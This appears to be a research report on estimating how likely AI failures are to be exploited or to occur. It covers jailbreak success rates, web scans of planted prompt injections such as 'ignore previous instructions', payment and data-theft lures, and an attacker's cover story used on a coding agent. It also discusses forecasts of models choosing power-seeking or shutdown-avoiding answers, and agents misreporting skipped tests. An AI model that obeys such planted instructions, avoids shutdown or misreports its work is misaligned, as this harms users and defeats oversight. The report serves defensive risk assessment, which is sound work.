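| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% |
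| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 99.7% |

The difference between 1.4% and 5.7% matters a great deal if attackers get ten tries and much less if they get a thousand.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 2% success rate could mean that every request works 2% of the time, or that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who repeats one request 100 times still has only a 2% chance of success. If half the requests work 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is again 2%, but the chance of at least one success from repeating one request 100 times is 49%. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating each request many times and reporting the results for each one separately.

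Developers can also interrupt the attempts. Suppose an account has a 5% chance of being closed after each failure. With a 2% success rate, the attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.29

An attacker with one account has a 29% chance of succeeding before it is closed, even if they would have kept trying forever. With three accounts the chance rises to 64%, so closing accounts is much less useful if new ones are free. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time may be a minor problem on a service that checks identities and a serious one on a service that doesn't. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody can stop them by closing an account.

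The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's new classifier. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. Whether that remaining risk matters depends on what the attacker receives, and Anthropic says the few responses that do get through aren't detailed enough to help.

### Whether the answer is any good

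Testers often count a jailbreak as successful when the model stops refusing, but the answer may be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Instructions for a weapon are hard to check because someone would have to try them, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers.

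They define the jailbreak tax as the proportion of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

Tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbroken version answers 40% correctly, the tax is 50%. All eight jailbreaks got past refusals on mathematics questions, but the tax was as high as 92%. It also varied greatly between jailbreaks that defeated refusals at similar rates, so that rate is a poor guide to how useful a jailbreak is.

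A team can include the jailbreak tax in its estimate. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the safeguards in 2% of attempts and 40% of the resulting answers are correct, so 0.8% of attempts give a correct answer. Over 100 attempts, the chance of getting past the safeguards at least once is 87%, but the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 55%. The attacker also has to recognise which answers are correct. That is easy for code, which they can run, and much harder for a laboratory procedure, which might take weeks to test.

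The study used models that are now well out of date, and the researchers had added the refusals artificially, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current jailbreaks. Testers can still use its method by taking the wrapping that got past a model's safeguards, applying it to ordinary coding problems, and checking how much worse the model does on them.

### Measuring gain with people

A correct answer may not change what someone can do. The most direct way to measure capability gain is to give people a task, let a random half use the model, and compare the results.

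*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little biology experience attempted tasks in a real laboratory that stood in for the work of making a virus. The experiment ran from June to August 2025. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

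Four of the 77 people with a language model (5.2%) and five of the 76 without one (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The language model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

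Because so few people finished, the trial could detect only a very large effect, and it does not rule out that the models helped. With groups of this size, the completion rate with a model would have had to be about 22%, more than triple the internet group's 6.6%, for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The estimate of 1.4 is compatible with slight harm, no effect or more than a doubling.

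The trial shows that good scores on written biology tests don't translate directly into success in the lab. But it tested only novices, whereas the CJS scale gives its highest score to jailbreaks that help experts. Its models date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so a team assessing a current model can't rely on this result for reassurance.

The trial measured how much models help beyond what the internet provides, which isn't quite what a jailbreak adds. Measuring that would take three groups instead of two: one using ordinary tools, one using the model with its safeguards on, and one using the jailbroken model. The gain from the jailbreak is the difference between the third group and whichever of the others does better, so it is zero if the safeguarded model already helps as much.

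Few teams could run such a trial for every jailbreak. For cyberattacks, it is much easier to run the comparison Anthropic made in June, which gives the same task to scanners and weaker models to see which produce the same result. The weaker models should get no more help than the original attacker had, because a model that can confirm a bug when shown the faulty line may be unable to find that line among a million others. Anthropic did not report how much guidance the weaker models received.

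### Effort in hours and dollars

The time skilled testers need to find a jailbreak gives some indication of how easy it is to discover. CNAS cites a test from January 2026 in which people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a system protected by Anthropic's defences and found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one would be below about 1 in 66,000 per attempt, with 95% confidence.

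That estimate holds only for the methods the testers used. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. This was a different company's model, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an estimate of difficulty can become outdated in a few months. Each estimate should therefore include who did the testing, what methods they had, and the number of hours.

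A team should also run known jailbreaks against each new model before paying specialists to look for others. 0DIN pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI models and keeps the jailbreaks they submit. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* reports that 11 jailbreaks already in that collection worked on Fable 5 before the one that made headlines. The count doesn't measure how useful any of them were to an attacker, but anyone with the same collection could have found them with almost no effort.

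Costs in dollars, like FAR.AI's, are easier to compare with what an attacker might earn. A $300 jailbreak is cheap for a criminal who expects to make $50,000 from it, but may deter someone who is only curious. The cost falls sharply once someone publishes the technique, because later users don't have to pay to find it.

### Can the scale predict misuse?

Ease of weaponization and discoverability both affect how likely a jailbreak is to be exploited, so the CJS scale is more useful for ranking than a measure of the worst outcome alone. But the scores come from expert judgement, and Anthropic has not fitted them to records of which jailbreaks people went on to misuse.

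The first version of EPSS also gave points for facts about a flaw, such as published exploit code, but its developers calculated the points from records of attacks. The CJS scale gives a public jailbreak full marks for discoverability because its designers consider public availability important. They are probably right, given how much published exploit code matters in software, but nobody has measured how much more often people misuse public jailbreaks than private ones.

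The likelihood axes may also fail to distinguish between jailbreaks, just as the exploitability part of CVSS barely distinguished between software flaws. If most reported jailbreaks are public and easy to use, they will get similar scores on these axes, and only capability gain and breadth will affect the ranking.

The scale also leaves out some things that affect likelihood, such as whether anyone wants what the jailbreak provides and how the developer would detect its use. It doesn't cover the tools and permissions of a particular deployment either, so each deployer would have to adjust the level. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most organisations never adjusted CVSS base scores.

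0DIN's scoring relies more on measurement. It combines the number of developers whose models a jailbreak affects, the share of tested models it works on, the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to, and the average quality of the output. A jailbreak that works on six of ten tested models gets 0.6 for the second component, and two testers using the same models should get similar results. A jailbreak scores higher if it affects models from several developers than if it affects several models from the same developer.

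The three schemes overlap only partly:

| What the scheme assesses | Anthropic (CJS) | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Yes | Yes, within "unlocks" | No |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of the output | Yes, within capability gain | No | Yes |
| Effort to use it | Yes | Partly, within "diffusion" | No |
| How easily people can obtain it | Yes | Yes | No |
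| Success in long agent tasks | No | Yes | No |
| Number of models affected | No | No | Yes |

0DIN's score is easier to reproduce, but a jailbreak could score very well by getting many models to give good answers that are already available in any library. The score works best as evidence of how many models a jailbreak works on and how good their output is. The team still has to judge separately how much capability an attacker gains.

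The industry has not settled on one scheme. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). A common scale might reduce the arguments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, in which developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are. It wouldn't settle who does the grading or how likely a jailbreak at a given level is to be exploited.

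Until somebody tests these scales against actual misuse, a team can make its own judgements easier to check by recording the measurements behind them. For a jailbreak, the team might write: "The jailbreak worked in 6 of 300 attempts on 20 requests, and two of the six answers were correct. A free scanner found the same flaw. The jailbreak was not public as of 1 December." If the jailbreak later appears on a forum or in an attack, the team can see which part of its estimate was wrong.

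## Using records of attacks on deployed AI systems

Scales such as Anthropic's are based on judgements about what attackers would find useful, while records of attacks are evidence of what people have tried. For ordinary software, sensors log millions of attempted attacks. AI systems seem to have no public equivalent, so the evidence comes from scans of the web, reports by AI companies and collections of incidents. This evidence is best for indirect prompt injection, because anyone can search public web pages for planted instructions. Most jailbreak attempts take place in conversations that only the AI provider can see.

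### Planted instructions on 1.2 billion URLs

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

The researchers collected typical phrases from earlier work, such as "ignore previous instructions", and produced variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns. The resulting 3,963 phrases matched text in 27,860 places. Many of the matches were in tutorials or news stories about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped the matches by similar wording and placement, inspected examples, and checked unresolved cases one by one. They kept a match only if it served as an instruction to an AI system, rather than describing or quoting one. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical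 information that a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there.

This left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. Those extra cases came from searching directly for the phrases, so only the Common Crawl cases can be used to estimate how common injections are.

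Most of the 15,387 prompts are near-copies of one another. When the researchers grouped prompts that shared most of their words, they got 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the prompts. The most frequent template, which instructs the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the dataset. Almost the same number of hosts sent a header called X-LLM, so these are probably the same hosts and may come from one operator or one piece of software. If so, a team that counted hosts could mistake one person's decision for a thousand separate attacks. Counting templates is more useful for ranking failures.

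The researchers also examined how long the injections lasted. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This figure may overstate how long injections last, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025 and so missed any that had been removed by then. Of the 4,608 injections written into a page's HTML, about a third had gone by January 2026.

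### Pranks, protests and a few attempts at theft

Khodayari and colleagues read the prompts and classified what their authors seemed to want. A prompt could have more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
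| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

One of the disruptive prompts asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. Some job advertisements tell any AI writing an application to begin with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. One CV instructs screening software to give the candidate full marks in every category and take five points off everyone else.

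Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Most of the rest were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job listings, and fewer than 2% were in user comments. Many of the injections are part of a dispute between publishers and the companies that collect their content, and a copyright notice addressed to AI crawlers is hard to call an attack. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, so by analogy an instruction to email someone a system's API keys would count even if every model ignored it.

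The rare categories matter more for ranking. Besides the 13 attempts to steal data, 157 injections tried to make an AI system run destructive commands, such as deleting a database. These two categories together appeared on at most 151 of the 11,722 affected pages, or 1.3%.

### How often models obeyed

To test whether the injections work, the researchers picked 100 different prompts and one page containing each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, which gave 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand.

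| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8% of the injections they read in plain text, the highest rate. Medium, large and closed-source models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format.

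Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to the information each one gives the model. Most injections are hidden from human readers, for example in a comment or in white text on a white background. HTML includes the evidence that the text was hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page.

A small part of the difference between HTML and plain text arises because HTML pages were often too long for a model to process, so some models avoided the injection only because they produced no output. Excluding those runs raises the injection success rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. This correction may be too small, because small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most vulnerable to injections.

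In six cases, a model's response included a warning about the injected instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

These trials measured whether a planted sentence changed a summary. They did not test agents with tools, and following an instruction to write in German is very different from sending someone's passwords to a stranger. The models tested included GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released newer ones.

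### From page counts to a likelihood

The Common Crawl figures can be turned into a rough estimate of exposure. Dividing 9,676 affected pages by 1.2 billion gives about 8 per million, so an agent that loaded a million random pages would meet about eight with an injection. Multiplying by the rates from the trials gives the number it would follow:

| Reader | Followed per million random page loads | Or about one in |
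|---|---|---|
| Small models, plain text | 0.65 | 1.6 million |
| All 13 models, plain text | 0.31 | 3.2 million |
| All 13 models, HTML or snapshot | 0.09 | 11 million |
| All 13 models, raw response | 0.02 | 62 million |

Even at the highest rate, a model would follow fewer than one injection per million page loads. But if a company's agents loaded a billion random pages a day as plain text, they would encounter about 8,000 pages with injections and follow about 310 of the injections. If 1.3% of the injections tried to steal data or run destructive commands, and these worked as often as the rest, the agents would follow about four of them a day.

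The estimate could be too high for an ordinary service. The 100 test prompts were all different, so a rare prompt counted as much as one with thousands of copies, and the common prompts may work less well. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 Common Crawl injections were in HTTP headers, which don't reach an agent that reads only the text of a page.

The count could also be too low. The search covered known phrases in plain wording, so it missed most injections in other languages and all those hidden in images. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a page without it.

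A larger problem is that agents don't load random pages. The 9,676 pages were on 285 hosts, an average of 34 each, so an agent that works on one of those sites might encounter injections repeatedly while most agents never see one. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites, which get much of the traffic. They were more common than average on some kinds of site, including job listings and shopping, even among popular sites.

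Suppose a recruiter uses an agent to screen CVs, and one applicant in a hundred has hidden an instruction in theirs. The agent's exposure is 10,000 per million documents, over 1,200 times the figure for random web pages. If the agent obeys 3.9% of hidden instructions, a batch of 500 CVs will contain five of them, and the chance that it obeys at least one is about 18%. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but a recruiter could measure the real rate by searching a few thousand old CVs for hidden text.

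The estimate doesn't apply to targeted attacks. Someone who wants the invoices in a particular mailbox will send a message to the assistant that reads that mailbox, so the number of injections on the web doesn't affect whether the assistant encounters one. The attacker can also test different wordings on a copy of the model and send the one that works best, so the 8% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for text they happened to find isn't an upper limit.

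The estimate is therefore useful only for ranking untargeted injections that an agent encounters during general browsing. The harm from these still depends on the agent's permissions.

### Google's scan and later finds

In April 2026 Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google published a similar scan, *AI threats in the wild*. They searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for well-known phrases. They used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results.

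They found much the same mixture of pranks, notes to guide AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that streams text forever. A few injections aimed at theft or destruction. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some told the AI to collect credentials and send them to an email address. Google judged that many of the malicious examples came from site owners running experiments or playing pranks, and that the injections telling the AI to delete files were unlikely to work.

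The most useful finding for ranking is that Google's scan did not turn up significant numbers of the working data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Published exploit code is among the best predictors of attacks on software, but at least until early 2026, publishing an advanced injection had not led many people to copy it on the public web.

Google found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Its post doesn't include the number of cases, so the increase could be from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the rate rose by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year. Exposure from random browsing would still be low. Google expects attempts to grow in scale and sophistication.

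Since then, other companies have found attacks intended to make money. The security company Forcepoint described a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for AI agents that can pay, and another that steered agents to a donation link. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more reuse but say their data do not show coordination.

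*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These findings are good reason to raise the estimated likelihood of exploitation for agents that can spend money. They don't show how much to raise it, because a list of discoveries doesn't include the total number of cases checked. Repeating the 1.2-billion-URL search on a snapshot from late 2026 would show whether the rate of eight per million has changed.

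### What AI companies see on their own services

Only AI companies can watch jailbreak attempts as they happen, and some publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually, and they told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm.

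This is evidence of exploitation in the strict sense. It also shows that capable attackers, who probably had access to technical expertise, relied on a cover story. If a team finds that the same story works on its own coding agent, it should rate that failure as likely to be exploited, even if the trick looks too simple to worry about.

In another case, involving Mexican government agencies, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and related tools from late December 2025 to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits, according to Claw Times' summary of an incident review by the security non-profit OWASP.

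Company reports can miss a lot of misuse. A provider can report only the misuse it detects, so a jailbreak that also evades its monitoring won't appear. It can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish and will tend to pick striking ones, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of how common a technique is.

The reports would be far more useful for ranking if providers stated, for each technique, how many accounts tried it in a month, how many succeeded, and how many conversations their monitoring covered. Other developers would learn more from knowing that, say, 340 accounts tried a role-play trick in October and 12 succeeded than from a detailed story about one spy group. Attackers could also learn from these figures which tricks work, so providers might prefer to share them privately.

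### Incident databases and the KEV catalogue

The AI Incident Database, the collection of news reports that Apruzzese and colleagues searched for gradient attacks, is a good record of public harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but it often misses attacks that victims keep quiet.

A more specialised index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries. Its table gives each one a date, a severity grade, categories from two OWASP lists and, where there is one, a CVE. It has no column for whether anyone attacked a real system, so readers can't use the table to tell a flaw that a criminal used from one that a researcher reported. Both can become "publicly disclosed incidents". OWASP's review covers 1 January to 11 April 2026 and describes eight major incidents. Neither collection is a random sample, and a team that used them to estimate a base rate for attacks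 would get very different answers.

CISA's KEV catalogue has a much stricter standard, and it includes some AI software. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Attackers were exploiting the flaw, so anyone running Langflow had to patch quickly. A missing login check let anyone who could reach the server run code on it, which would have been just as dangerous whatever model the agents used. An entry like this shows that attackers are interested in AI infrastructure, but it gives almost no information about which model behaviours they exploit.

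Some prompt injection flaws have CVEs. Nagaraja and Bahsi based their medical assistant's score for direct injection on CVE-2024-5184 and its score for indirect injection on CVE-2025-46059. CISA could add such a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities if attackers used it. It could not add most jailbreaks, because the catalogue requires a CVE and a clear remedy, and most jailbreaks have no CVE and often no clear remedy. Their absence from the catalogue is therefore not evidence that people aren't using them.

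### How OWASP weighed incidents against opinion

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. OWASP (2026) describes the August 2026 edition as based on thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's announcement a month later that the project tested experts' views against the record of these incidents to improve its priorities.

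According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to sort into categories. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning wrong answers that people or other software act on, ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The two matched most closely on the risk of giving agents too many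 tools and permissions, a sponsor of the project says in OWASP's announcement. That risk rose from sixth place to third.

OWASP kept prompt injection at number one and attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop injections that few successful ones reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) goes further and says the low count means the defences are working.

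That may be true, but the count would also be low for other reasons. A successful injection against one company's assistant is usually not a flaw in a product that other people install, so it may never get a CVE. A classifier might file an attack under its result, such as leaked data, rather than the injection that caused it. Or attackers may not be using the technique much yet, which would fit Google's scan. If defences explain the low count, a team that relaxes them will see more attacks, but if attackers aren't interested, the team could spend its time on something else. The incident data don't include logs of blocked attempts, which could help to separate these explanations.

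Records from vulnerability databases have a more basic limitation as evidence of likelihood: they show that a flaw exists, but not necessarily that anyone has exploited it. Someone may have found the flaw in a laboratory and reported it before anyone could use it. Calling all 7,714 records "incidents" hides the distinction CISA carefully draws between exploitable and exploited flaws. Misinformation presents a different difficulty because it usually needs no attacker and depends on how often a model is wrong.

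The weights are also a judgement. OWASP's leaders say they limited the incident data to a quarter of the weight so that one noisy year could not override the experts, which is a reasonable precaution. With two or three more years of data, they could instead choose the weights by checking which mixture best predicts later incidents.

The order of the ten categories is of limited help to a team with its own list of failures, because each category groups together very different failures. The method is more useful to such a team, which can rank its failures by opinion, rank them again by its own incident records, and look closely at where the two rankings differ most.

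### Could someone train an EPSS for AI failures?

No published model appears to forecast the exploitation of jailbreaks or prompt injections the way EPSS does for CVEs. Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack paths that are fairly similar in form to EPSS, but they did not fit their scores to records of attacks.

EPSS covers the few prompt injections that have a CVE. A low score for one of these is weak evidence of safety, because an instruction hidden in an email is unlikely to match a network sensor's signatures.

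A general public model isn't feasible yet, because the current records lack the ingredients that EPSS depends on:

- Most AI failures have no shared identifier, so nobody can reliably match a jailbreak in one company's report to the same jailbreak in another's.
- The number of independent cases is small. The first version of EPSS learned from 921 exploited flaws. OWASP's review found eight major incidents in just over three months, and at that pace it would take more than 30 years to reach 921.
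- Few records show that nobody exploited a failure. If a jailbreak is missing from every report, people may have ignored it, or used it where nobody was looking.
- Reports often give the date of publication and not the date of the first attack.

The larger collections don't solve this. The 7,000 entries in the incident index would be enough if they recorded attacks consistently, but they mix attacks with disclosures. The 15,387 web injections reduce to 363 templates, 144 of which occur only once. Splitting the injections at random into training and test data would put many copies of the most common template in both, so a model could score well by recognising it. To prevent this, a researcher would have to keep all copies of a template on the same side of the split.

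The same problem arises when developers train defences. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may contain repeats of the same one.

Two narrower models look possible now. One would forecast which injection templates will spread on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues have published their prompts with labels for template and aim, and Common Crawl releases a new snapshot every month. A researcher could search each snapshot for every template, count the new hosts that had adopted it, and test whether wording, aim or placement predicts the next month's growth. The resulting data would include identifiers, dates and templates that failed to spread. The model would predict attempts, most of them harmless, and would miss injections in email and private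 documents.

The other is a private model that a large AI provider trains on its own traffic. The provider would give each known jailbreak technique an identifier and record every month whether any account had tried it. Suppose it tracks 40 techniques, 20 of which are public. Over the next month its monitoring detects 10 of the public techniques and 2 of the private ones:

| Technique | Tracked | Seen in the next month | Share | 95% range |
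|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20 | 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Private | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |

The provider could start by giving a new public technique a 50% chance of appearing within a month and a new private one a 10% chance. These estimates have wide ranges, but they are based on data, and the provider gets more each month. Once it had data on a few hundred techniques, it could include other factors, such as a technique's success rate in testing or the skill required.

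Like the sensors behind EPSS, this monitoring would find only attempts it can recognise. If it detects public techniques more easily because their wording is known, it will exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The provider could check for this by having people read a random sample of conversations and count the attempts the monitoring missed. Suciu and colleagues' correction for missing exploit records could then reduce the error.

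A company that only deploys AI systems will rarely record enough attacks to fit a statistical model of any kind, but it can still collect evidence. It could set up a decoy email assistant with a public address and no access to anything valuable, then count the messages that contain instructions for an AI. If three of the 6,000 messages the decoy received in a month contained such instructions, the company could estimate the exposure of the kind of system it runs at one in 2,000 messages. This estimate would cover attackers who send messages widely, but not those who target a particular employee's mailbox.

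## Estimating how often a failure will occur without an attacker

Many failures happen without an attacker, such as when a chatbot invents a court case or a coding agent reports running tests that it skipped. Records of attacks don't show how often these failures occur, so a team estimates the failure rate per response and multiplies it by the number of responses.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines once in ten million responses. A service that produces a billion responses a day will have about 100 cases daily. If the developer tests 10,000 prompts before release, the chance of seeing at least one case is 0.1%. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that for this reason, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

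The rate and the volume must use the same unit. If an agent fails at one step in 10,000 and a typical task takes 200 steps, about 2% of tasks will include a failure.

A single rate can also mix trivial errors with serious ones. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) therefore counts errors per million queries at six levels of severity. Two small open models made roughly 53,000 to 63,000 errors per million above the threshold it treats as catastrophic, and two much larger ones made about 3,000.

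### What a clean test can rule out

If a failure has probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

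| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Daily cases still possible at a billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that observing no failures does not mean the failure rate is zero. They cite a study that found no misgrading by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930.

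The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Running the same 50 prompts 200 times each also gives 10,000 results, but they provide little evidence about other prompts.

Ranking failures by their upper bounds moves those with little testing up the list. A failure that never occurred in 300 tests gets a bound 1,000 times as high as one that never occurred in 300,000. That difference justifies more testing, but it is little reason to fix the less-tested failure first. A team that needs a single best guess can use the standard correction of adding half a failure to the count, so zero failures in 10,000 tests gives an estimated rate of about 1 in 20,000.

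### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Even when a test produces no failures, some prompts come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast what will happen with many more prompts.

The first step is to measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many responses to the same prompt and count how many show it. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, researchers can calculate its probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

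Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts, so the method uses only the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. It then fits a straight line:

ln(share of prompts that score higher) = a × score + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which this relationship is nearly straight at the top end. To forecast the score of the riskiest of n prompts, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n.

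In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same fraction. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, so the fraction is three quarters. The next values are 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
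|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1 million | 5.4% (forecast) |

The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen threshold. The researchers also estimate the chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once. They draw a probability for each prompt from the measured and forecast values, then combine these probabilities as they would the EPSS scores of several flaws on one server.

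The first test of the method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of a factor of more than 200. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the first method.

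The experiments on misaligned actions are closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test set had made a misaligned answer more than 50% likely, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose the misaligned answer were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with a factor of more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

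Those are good results for events that had not yet occurred, but a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. To rank failures, a team also needs the expected number of failures, which depends on the average elicitation probability across all prompts. The researchers did not forecast total risk for misaligned actions. They did forecast it for dangerous information, but the typical error with 1,000 test prompts was a factor of about 20, which could easily reorder a list.

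The forecasts are also sensitive to which ten prompts happen to rank highest, and they assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as test prompts. The largest deployment in the study was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast, with a safeguard to discourage them from becoming more predictable by becoming riskier.

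### Measuring rates that are too low to count

Sampling enough responses to measure a very low elicitation probability takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make the failure more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model fails in 10% of responses, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those failing responses. The original model's failure rate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000.

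This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and the gain was greatest when the failure was rare. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers measured with 20 harmless but leading questions for each.

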